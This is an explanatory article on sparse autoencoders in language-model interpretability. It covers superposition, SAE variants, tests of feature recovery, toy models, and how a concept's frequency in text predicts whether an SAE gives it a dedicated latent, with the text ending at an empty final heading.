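# Concept frequency and which features sparse autoencoders recover

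## What is a sparse autoencoder, and when has it recovered a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. An SAE may have thousands or millions of units, called latents, but only a few are active on any one piece of text. Many latents respond to something recognisable, such as a country, a chemical element or an error in computer code. But an SAE may have a latent for gold and none for an obscure metal, and how often a concept appears in text is a strong predictor of whether its latent is missing. Measuring this relationship takes care because "frequency" can refer to more than one body of text, and researchers use different tests of whether an SAE has found a concept.

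### Neurons, features and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the token's activation. A single entry in this list, called a neuron, usually doesn't correspond to a single concept. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, when Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for the entry that best represented an apostrophe, they found that it carried different information at different levels of activity.

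The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles, so each neuron responds to many features. This remains a hypothesis, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network with more than enough neurons to give each feature its own.

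Superposition presupposes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a feature is a direction in the space of activations. Adding the direction to an activation pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto it measures how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts work this way, and every activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions. The weak version claims this only for some concepts. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of simple linear classifiers and of steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a single direction. They also list counterexamples to the strong version, such as models that arrange dates in a circle. An SAE can only rebuild activations as sums of directions, so it is likely to split a concept with a different shape across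 several directions or miss it entirely.

### The equations, with an example

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a number for each of its M latents; the decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's own direction d and adds up the results:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_M d_M

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. The rows of the matrix W_enc are the encoder directions, the b terms are constant offsets (biases), and x̂ is the reconstruction. M is the dictionary size, and the average number of non-zero entries in f on one token is L0. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

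‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the activations f, and λ sets its weight. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so ordinary gradient training can't minimize it. Most implementations also fix the length of each d at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening d, without making f any sparser.

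Suppose an SAE has four latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), and its encoder directions are the same, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues. Latent 1 fires on metals and latent 2 on French text. The word "plomb", French for lead, has the two-dimensional activation x = (2.2, 1.6). The four dot products with x are 2.2, 2.6, −0.04 and −1.6. Adding biases of −1.2, −0.6, 0 and 0 and applying the ReLU gives f = (1, 2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which is exactly x. The first dot product is 2.2 rather than 1 because directions 1 and 2 overlap, so the French component of x adds 1.2 to it, which the bias subtracts.

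Because of the L1 penalty, this exact solution does not have the lowest loss. At λ = 0.32, its loss is 0.32 × 3 = 0.96. Lowering both active latents by 0.1 gives the reconstruction (2.04, 1.52), with an error of 0.032 and a penalty of 0.896. The total is 0.928, the lowest loss possible with these four directions. The L1 penalty thus makes an SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present. This effect is called shrinkage, and much of the later work on SAE design tries to avoid it.

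Real SAEs are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token on average.

### How the variants enforce sparsity

The original SAE design uses a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values on each token, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) scaled them up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the largest values across a whole batch, with an average of k per token, so that a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU SAEs, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced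 in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged. They penalise the number of active latents instead of the size of their values. Matryoshka SAEs, described by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, can use the BatchTopK sparsity rule, but they require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This pushes general concepts into the early latents.

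### Whose frequency?

The frequency of a concept in the language model's training text is the share of tokens that express it, and it bears on whether the model has a feature for the concept at all. An SAE is trained on activations collected by running the model over a corpus that need not resemble the model's own training text. For instance, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A concept can be common in one corpus and rare in the other. Templeton and colleagues used a mixture very similar to the text on which Anthropic had trained Sonnet, so they could not tell which of the two frequencies mattered.

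Firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a latent is active, depends on the SAE as well as the text. It can be higher or lower than the frequency of the matching concept. Many of the country latents in Sonnet fire on descriptions of a country as well as its name, so they fire more often than the name appears. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them; other latents fire on the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't".

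Even the count of how often a concept appears is an estimate. Templeton and colleagues searched text for the concept's name with a space on either side. For the element lead, this search also finds the verb "lead".

### Power laws and Zipf's law

Frequencies of words, and probably of concepts, span many orders of magnitude. A common way to describe such a spread is a power law: rank the features from most to least common, and let the frequency of the i-th be p_i ∝ i^(−s). On a plot with logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −s. Zipf's law is the case s = 1, in which the tenth most common item is ten times rarer than the first, and the millionth ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If the most common feature appears on one token in 100, the rest follow:

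| Rank of the feature | s = 0.5 | s = 1 (Zipf's law) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The exponent also determines what share of all feature occurrences comes from rare features. Among a million features under Zipf's law (s = 1), the thousand most common account for about 52% of occurrences. At s = 0.5, they account for about 3%. Papers sometimes call either distribution "Zipfian". For example, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of artificial activations for testing SAEs, uses the word for an exponent of 0.5.

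### Tests of recovery

The most intuitive test is whether a latent's description names the concept. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet describe what each one fires on. A human rater then decided whether any description singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. For example, "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but replacing "such as" with "especially" would make it just pass.

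This test is only as good as the descriptions, which tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit from earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high explanation score, a measure of how well a description predicts when a unit fires, although the unit ignores most uses of the word. Korznikov and colleagues also found that latents were rated nearly as interpretable when parts of the SAE were frozen at random values or kept close to them, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for normal training.

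Labelled text allows a stricter test, which treats each latent as a detector for the concept and measures its precision (the share of its firings that fall on the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the SAE's score for the concept is the highest F1 among its latents. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 50 of them after "don't" or "can't", and a latent fires on exactly those 50. A rater given the description "stop" would pass this latent, but as a detector of the word it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of only about 0.1.

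F1 depends on how common the concept is in the test text, a weakness that matters a good deal for rare concepts. Suppose a latent fires on every mention of an element that occurs once in a million tokens, but also fires by mistake on one token in 100,000. In natural text, the mistakes outnumber the hits by ten to one, and F1 is about 0.17. On a test set in which half the examples mention the element, the same latent scores almost 1. Anyone comparing common and rare concepts therefore needs to state how the test text was put together.

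A low F1 does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the feature, either. On the artificial activations of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where every feature is a direction by construction, the best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The same concept in the same activations can also score well with one SAE design and badly with another. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it scores badly on a concept that no such boundary can separate from its neighbours. A TopK latent fires only when its activation is among the k largest, so the region where it fires has a different shape.

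Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, add that the answer can depend on whether one starts from the concept or from the latent. In their illustration, a search for latents that cover "tiger" finds one that fires on every tiger, but checking what else activates that latent shows that it fires on cars too.

When researchers construct the activations themselves, they know the true features and can compare them directly with the SAE's decoder directions, without using labels. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For each true feature, Korznikov and colleagues take the highest cosine similarity with any decoder direction and use 0.8 as the cut-off for recovery. Good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery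 by this standard. In an experiment with 3,200 equally frequent features, their BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

Yet a latent can fail to fire for a feature even when their cosine is nearly perfect, because the decoder direction does not determine when the latent fires. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small model that represented 22 features in eight dimensions, and then trained a TopK SAE on its activations. All 22 features had a decoder direction with a cosine above 0.90. For two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the matching latent fired in none of the 500 samples that contained the feature. The small model had stored these two features as exact opposites of two others. Each pair shared one latent, which fired for only one member because latents take only positive values.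 Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, so both members counted as recovered.

Keeping the sign would have exposed these two errors, but it would not expose every failure. In a deliberately degraded SAE, Bal found a matching latent, with a cosine of 0.92, that did not fire because other latents had larger activations and filled the top k. Cosine similarity and F1 can even move in opposite directions across a whole SAE. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of their features more variable, cosine similarity improved and F1 fell for every type of SAE they tried. Cosine similarity improved because strong firings made the directions easier to find, and F1 fell because weak firings became hard to tell from noise.

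## How does a feature's frequency affect whether a network gives it its own dimension?

An SAE learns only from a language model's activations, so it can find a concept only if those activations encode it at least partly. Because nobody has a complete list of the model's features, researchers study the effect of frequency in toy models, very small networks trained on artificial features whose frequencies they set. In these models, the most frequent features tend to get nearly a full dimension each, rarer ones share dimensions, and the rarest may not be represented at all.

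### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced the model on which most later work builds. Its input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each entry x_i is zero with probability S_i and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1, so the frequency of feature i is p_i = 1 − S_i. The model compresses the list into a vector h with only m entries, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

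h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h plays the part of a language model's activation, and W_i, the i-th column of W, is the direction that stands for feature i. Training minimises the loss

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts.

Training can leave a feature in one of three states. If the feature's vector W_i has length near zero, the model doesn't represent the feature, and the best it can do is output a constant for it. If W_i has length near 1 and is orthogonal to the other features' vectors, the feature has its own dimension. If W_i has length near 1 but overlaps with other features' vectors, the feature shares its dimensions with them, which is called superposition.

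The model can store more features than it has dimensions only if it has a ReLU. Without one, a model with m dimensions keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues got the same result for 20 features in five dimensions when every feature was always active. As they made the features rarer, the model began to store extra ones, at first in "antipodal pairs", in which two features have exactly opposite directions.

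### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one dimension, W is a pair of numbers. W = (1, 0) drops the second feature, (0, 1) drops the first, and (1, −1) stores both as an antipodal pair. In the last case h = x_1 − x_2, and with no bias the two outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). An input of (0.7, 0) gives h = 0.7 and is reconstructed exactly. An input of (0.7, 0.4) gives h = 0.3 and is reconstructed as (0.3, 0), so both outputs are too low by 0.4. This error, called interference, occurs only when both features are active. Independent features with frequencies p_1 and p_2 are both active on a fraction p_1p_2 of inputs.

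Averaging over all strengths gives the exact costs. If both features have importance 1, sharing costs p_1p_2/3. Dropping the second feature costs p_2/3 − p_2²/4, where the subtracted term is what the model saves by outputting the feature's average value. For two equally frequent features:

| Frequency of each feature | Cost of dropping one | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
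| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing gives the lower loss once the frequency falls below 4/7, and at a frequency of 0.01 its loss is about a hundred times lower. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, make the same comparison for a model of any width. They start from m features with a dimension each and add one more opposite an existing feature. If each feature has frequency p, this removes loss of order p and adds loss of order p², so for rare, independent features a model without superposition never has the lowest loss.

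Elhage and colleagues mapped the outcomes in a phase diagram. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first and the frequency of both from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten models at each point. The result switched abruptly between dropping one feature, dropping the other and sharing the dimension. Features that differ in importance must be rarer for sharing to be the best option. By the formulas above, if one feature matters ten times as much as the other, their frequency must be below 0.16.

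The exact boundaries are less general than the trade-off behind them. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature model without biases and found another regime when both features are frequent and important, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the model can't tell the features apart. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the diagrams and found that they look quite different with other activation functions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats any such boundary as specific to the feature distribution, activation function and training objective that produced it.

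### Feature dimensionality and unequal frequencies

With more features, sharing comes in degrees. Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies by its feature dimensionality:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the model represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature with its own dimension has D = 1, a member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature the model doesn't represent has D = 0. When a model packs its features efficiently, the D values add up to about m, so a higher D for one feature leaves less for the others.

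Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of unequal frequencies by training a model with five equally important features in two dimensions. When each feature had a frequency of 0.05, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, with D = 2/5 for each. They then changed the frequency of one feature and left the other four alone. The other directions moved away from that feature's direction when it fired more often and toward it when it fired less often. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed. The other four features formed two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's vector went to zero.

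A rare feature can share a dimension with little interference, because it seldom fires together with the other features there. But rarity also reduces the gain from representing the feature, since an error that occurs on one input in a million adds little to the loss. For a rare feature in an antipodal pair, the gain is about p_2/3 and the interference about p_1p_2/3, where p_2 is the feature's frequency and p_1 is its partner's. Both shrink in proportion to p_2, so the feature is worth storing however rare it is, provided its partner is not active most of the time.

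The pentagon is different because part of the loss arises when the rare feature is absent. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, so when a neighbour fires with strength 1, the rare feature's output is 0.31 when it should be zero. These errors occur as often as the neighbours fire, however rare the feature itself is. With fixed directions, no bias and only one feature firing at a time, storing the fifth feature lowers the loss only if it fires at least about a quarter as often as each neighbour. A negative bias can suppress the errors, but it also weakens the output when a feature is present. Antipodal pairs avoid the problem because their overlap is negative, so the ReLU sets the unwanted output to zero.

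### Power-law frequencies

Elhage and colleagues varied frequency for one feature at a time and said they were far from a general theory of the unequal case. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave all features the same importance and power-law frequencies, with an exponent s between 0 and 2. Most of their models had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks a network's weights slightly at every training step.

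With ordinary weight decay, superposition was weak. The models represented the most frequent features, roughly as many as they had dimensions, and left out the rest. The loss was close to the total frequency of the omitted features times their average squared strength, 4/3. If feature frequencies followed Zipf's law, such a model would still have a large loss, because the frequencies of the rare features it omits add up to a large total.

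Liu and colleagues then reversed the weight decay so that it pushed every W_i towards length 1. All 1,000 features now had a direction, partly because the reversed decay penalised lengths near zero. The most frequent features, up to about m²/2 of them, had directions nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean squared overlap of about 1/m (an angle of roughly 84 degrees for m = 100). The rarer features had larger overlaps, and in some models their directions almost coincided. Liu and colleagues add that this division into two groups is too simple, and that a feature's separation from the others probably decreases continuously as its frequency falls.

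Guo and colleagues removed that complication by training without weight decay. They began with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow models, some features had directions of ordinary length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though the features were identical. The first group grew as the models got wider, and at about 350 dimensions it included every feature. According to their theory, the width needed to represent all n features grows as E log(n/E), where E is the average number active at once. Features interfere more when more of them are active together, and extra dimensions reduce that interference.

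When feature frequencies followed a power law, frequent features were more likely to be represented, and Guo and colleagues model a widening network as adding features in order of frequency. A steeper power law raised the width needed to fit every feature. Even in models wide enough for all of them, frequent features occupied more dimensions and had less interference. Represented and absent features were clearly separated only up to a power-law exponent of about s = 1. At s = 2, the lengths of the feature vectors fell gradually with frequency rank, with no cut-off between the two groups. Zipf's law is near the edge of the range with a clear separation, so text may not have a sharp frequency below which features disappear.

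In Liu and colleagues' models, the most frequent features had the longest directions, but in Guo and colleagues' models, frequent features had slightly shorter directions than other represented features. The reversed weight decay may explain the difference. A direction's length shows whether the network represents a feature, but doesn't reliably show how much of a dimension the feature has to itself.

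These results all describe fully trained models, and rare features take longer to learn. Bal trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature should end up with its own dimension at any frequency. In the first run, about 8% of the features appeared to be in superposition at a frequency of 0.05, and about 82% at a frequency of 0.01. The cause was too little training. A rare feature appears in few batches, so the weights that represent it receive few useful updates. A language model is trained on a finite amount of text, so some of its rare features may be poorly separated even where it has room for them.

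### Real words

Artificial features are usually independent, but words tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) kept the toy model but took its inputs from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each feature was one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions, and its value was 1 if the word occurred in a passage and 0 if it didn't. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could explain at least half of the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a ReLU. More than half of the vocabulary was in neither group, and the paper describes a tail of relatively uncommon words that the models reconstructed badly.

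Correlations between words complicate the effect of frequency, because interference between words that occur together can improve reconstruction. The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly independent dimension, and the model barely reconstructed it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, however, the model explained more than half of the word's variance, because other words about the band supplied the missing signal. Those words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". Even badly reconstructed words tended to lie near words with related meanings, so a rare word's direction can indicate its subject without letting the model reliably tell whether the word is present.

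Evidence from full-size language models is more limited. Liu and colleagues examined the output layers of four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with up to about 70 billion parameters. These layers contain one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Token frequencies followed a power law with s close to 1, and every token had a vector of substantial length, although the tokens far outnumbered the dimensions. This shows superposition for tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether the middle layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, represent rare concepts. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training objective may lead a model to give even an unimportant token a non-zero vector, because the model has to keep that token's probability low in most contexts.

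### What this predicts for text, and for SAEs

If language models behave like these toy models, their most common features should have directions nearly at right angles to one another. Rarer features should overlap more and interfere more with one another, and the rarest should be absent. The frequencies that separate these groups depend on the width of the layer, how many features are active at once and how useful each feature is for predicting text, which frequency alone doesn't determine. The frequency below which features are absent may be very low. Elhage and colleagues remark that language models have information about several of the paper's authors, even though they presume these people are mentioned in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

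An SAE can't recover a feature that the layer it was trained on doesn't store. In the toy model, if W_i is zero, changing x_i doesn't change h = Wx. Every latent is computed from h, so no latent changes either, whatever the dictionary size or sparsity rule. A latent could still fire on related features and so appear to detect the missing one. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, the model recovered "mbar", a unit of air pressure, with the help of words such as "barometric", but could not recover it in an unusual context.

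Elhage and colleagues found that when two features always fire together and the model lacks room for both, their directions can collapse into one. The activation then depends only on the sum of their strengths, so no SAE can recover the two values separately. In an antipodal pair, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, so the sign of the activation along that dimension shows which feature is active, as long as only one is. When Bal's SAE gave such a pair a single latent that fired for only one member, the activations still contained the information about the other.

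## How common must a concept be to get its own latent?

An SAE trained on a language model's activations may have no latent for a feature that the model stores. Templeton and colleagues measured how common a concept had to be to get its own latent in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The threshold depended on the number of alive latents, meaning those that fire at least once on a large sample of text. In an SAE with N alive latents, a concept had about an even chance of getting its own latent if its name appeared roughly once in N tokens. For the largest SAE, this was about once in 12 million tokens.

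### The Sonnet measurement

Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. Concept frequency may explain the gap. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while those mentioned rarely or never did not.

They then tested this pattern on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose single-word concepts across a wide range of frequencies and preferred words with few other common meanings. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting its name in a proxy for the SAEs' training text. To decide whether an SAE had a latent dedicated to a concept, a human rater read descriptions of the five most active latents, as in the test described earlier.

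Plots of the share of concepts with a latent against concept frequency show that the larger of the three SAEs consistently had latents for rarer concepts. Within each SAE, latents began to appear at a similar frequency in all four categories, so an SAE that had latents for fairly rare animals also had them for fairly rare vegetables.

### The threshold rule

Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as not firing once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their approximate shares of dead latents give the number of alive latents in each SAE, and one over that number gives an estimate of the threshold:

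| SAE | Total latents | Dead | Alive | Estimated threshold | Mentions per billion tokens at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 in 1.03 million tokens | 970 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million tokens | 85 |

In all three SAEs, concepts became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly lower than this estimate. A fruit whose name appears 200 times in a billion tokens would therefore probably lack a latent in the two smaller SAEs and have one in the largest.

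The largest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and the threshold fell by a factor of about 11. A larger dictionary therefore lowers the threshold only if the extra latents stay alive, which depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it.

Templeton and colleagues also multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents in the SAE and replotted the results. The three curves then nearly coincided, forming a single S-shape on a logarithmic frequency axis. The same product of frequency and alive latents thus gave about the same chance of a dedicated latent in every SAE. Because the curve rises gradually, some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it do.

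### How much does Zipf's law explain?

In a footnote that they call speculative, Templeton and colleagues suggest that the rule may be connected to Zipf's law. A simple model shows how. Suppose that the i-th most common concept has frequency p_i = C i^(−s), and that an SAE with N alive latents gives one latent to each of the N most common concepts. The rarest concept with a latent then has the frequency

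p_N = C N^(−s).

Under Zipf's law (s = 1), the threshold is C/N, so doubling the number of alive latents, N, halves it. Between the smallest and the largest Sonnet SAE, N grows by a factor of 11.4. The threshold should fall by the same factor if s = 1, by a factor of 3.4 if s = 0.5, and by a factor of 39 if s = 1.5. Multiplying the frequencies by N would make the curves line up only if s is close to 1, and they did approximately line up.

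Some separate evidence suggests that concept names follow such a distribution. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, an open language model. A few names, such as the United States and France, were very common, and most were far rarer. The paper calls the distribution Zipfian, but that term does not always mean an exponent of exactly 1. Countries are also only one category of concept.

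Zipf's law is less able to explain why the threshold is close to 1/N in particular. In the simple model the threshold is C/N, where C is the frequency of the most common concept. A threshold near 1/N would require the most common concept to occur on almost every token. If it instead occurs on one token in 100, an SAE with 11.7 million alive latents should have latents for concepts that appear only once in 1.2 billion tokens. The threshold in the largest Sonnet SAE was about a hundred times higher.

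One possible explanation is that most latents represent something other than the next most common concept. Larger SAEs often divide a broad latent into narrower ones. For example, one San Francisco latent in the 1M SAE became eleven in the 34M SAE. If only one alive latent in 100 represented a new concept, the threshold would be 1/N, and it would stay inversely proportional to N as long as that share stayed the same. Another possibility is that the most common concepts are closer together in frequency than Zipf's law implies. If the i-th concept had frequency 1/(i + 99), the most common would appear on one token in 100, and the millionth on about one in a million. The Sonnet measurements don't distinguish between these explanations.

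The simple model also predicts the wrong shape for the curve. If an SAE learned concepts strictly in order of frequency, every concept above the threshold would have a latent and none below it would, so the curve would be a step instead of an S. Errors in the word counts could smooth the step into an S, but so could any property besides frequency that makes some concepts easier to learn than others.

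### A concept that appears once in a billion tokens

Templeton and colleagues apply the rule to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and conclude that an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one dedicated to that concept. That is about 85 times as many alive latents as their largest SAE had. If 65% of the latents still died, the SAE would need about 2.9 billion in total.

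A larger SAE would also need more training data. Suppose an SAE learns a latent only after its training text has included the concept k times. The rarest concepts in a dictionary with N alive latents have a frequency of about 1/N, so each appears about T/N times in T tokens of text. Reaching k appearances therefore takes at least kN tokens, so the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. If k were 100, an illustrative value, an SAE with 11.7 million alive latents would need about 1.2 billion tokens, and one with a billion would need 100 billion. Templeton and colleagues assume that the required number of mentions is fixed.

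The computation needed for training grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so 85 times as many latents and 85 times as much data would take about 7,000 times as much computation. A developer who aimed only for the lowest training loss might not increase both equally. In the experiments on Sonnet, as the available computation increased, the number of latents that gave the lowest loss grew somewhat faster than the number of training steps. If that trend continued, larger SAEs would be trained on fewer and fewer examples of their rarest concepts, and might fail to learn them.

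Sonnet probably represents many concepts this rare. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah notes that the largest SAE has latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude has also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah guesses that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. By the threshold rule, concepts a hundred times rarer need a hundred times as many alive latents, or about 1.2 billion. Templeton and colleagues expect extracting every feature from every layer with their methods to take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

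These figures rely on extrapolating the rule far beyond the data. The three SAEs' counts of alive latents span an 11-fold range, and a billion is 85 times the largest of those counts. The definition of "alive" would also have to change, because a latent that fires once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million and would almost always count as dead.

### Are the word counts accurate enough?

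The count for a concept can be too high or too low. Choosing words with few other meanings reduces false matches but doesn't remove them, as the element lead shows. The search also misses "gold" before a comma or a full stop, because it requires a space on either side of the name, and it doesn't count the symbol "Au" or the word for gold in other languages. Some of Sonnet's latents respond to a concept across languages, such as the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which fires on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek.

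These errors affect the estimated position of the threshold more than how it changes with dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues used the same counts for all three SAEs, so miscounting alone could not have made the threshold fall as the number of latents grew. But if the search found only half of the mentions of every concept, the true threshold would be about 2/N instead of 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. The finding that the threshold is "slightly" below 1/N is therefore too imprecise to base a theory on.

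Undercounting may also be worse for rare concepts, which would distort the curve near the threshold. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models know back to their training text, compared simple name searches with an index of the entities each passage mentions. The index found more text about less common entities than searches for their standard names did. For some entities of medium frequency, name searches found no documents. Adding alternative names to the searches found more text, but much of the increase was probably noise from ambiguous names.

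### Does the test find the right latents?

The test checks only the five most active latents on one token, although a token could activate up to about 300 on average, so it would miss a dedicated latent that ranked sixth. This problem could be worse in larger SAEs, where several narrow latents may replace one broad latent in the top five.

The Sonnet test always looks at just five latents, which does help when comparing SAEs of different sizes, because larger dictionaries don't get extra candidates that could match a concept by accident. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found this effect when they matched latents to concepts that people had labelled in images. Even in an SAE with random, untrained weights, the best matches improved as the dictionary grew. Searching all 34 million latents in the Sonnet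 SAE would have the same problem.

The test can also accept a latent that is only loosely connected to the concept. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming latents after the examples that activate them most strongly. According to this critique, most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent is unrelated to the bridge. The test on Sonnet relies on written descriptions of latents, so it may also overstate how specific they are.

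A latent can have the right name and still miss most occurrences of its concept. Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of several concepts, then checked whether the latents named after those concepts fired anywhere in the relevant passages. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not, even in passages with very high ratings. For example, the brain-science latent never fired in a passage about the growth of nerve fibres that received the top rating for brain science. Latents may be more reliable for much narrower concepts, such as a single fruit or element. Still, a concept can pass the threshold in the Sonnet measurement without having a latent that detects it well.

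### What else could explain the missing latents?

Templeton and colleagues trained all three SAEs on one layer, halfway through Sonnet. Sonnet can list every London borough, but that doesn't show that this layer has a separate direction for each. The layer might represent some boroughs through combinations of other features, or Sonnet might represent them mainly in later layers. Some of the missing 40% may therefore reflect how the layer represents boroughs rather than a failure of the SAE.

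The comparison between SAEs is stronger evidence on this point. Both SAEs use activations from the same layer, so when the 34M SAE has a latent for a concept and the 1M SAE doesn't, the layer must contain some information about the concept that the smaller SAE did not extract. The number of latents may not be the only reason. The researchers chose the 34M SAE's number of training steps to suit its computing budget, and longer training could also have helped it learn rarer concepts.

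The results also come from concepts that are easy to count. The rule holds across elements, cities, animals and foods, but all four categories consist of things with common one-word names. The Sonnet SAEs have latents for sarcasm and for errors in computer code, and searching for a single word can't measure how often those occur. An abstract concept might need more examples than a vegetable does, because it takes more varied forms, or fewer, if it helps the SAE reconstruct many different activations.

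### Evidence from other models

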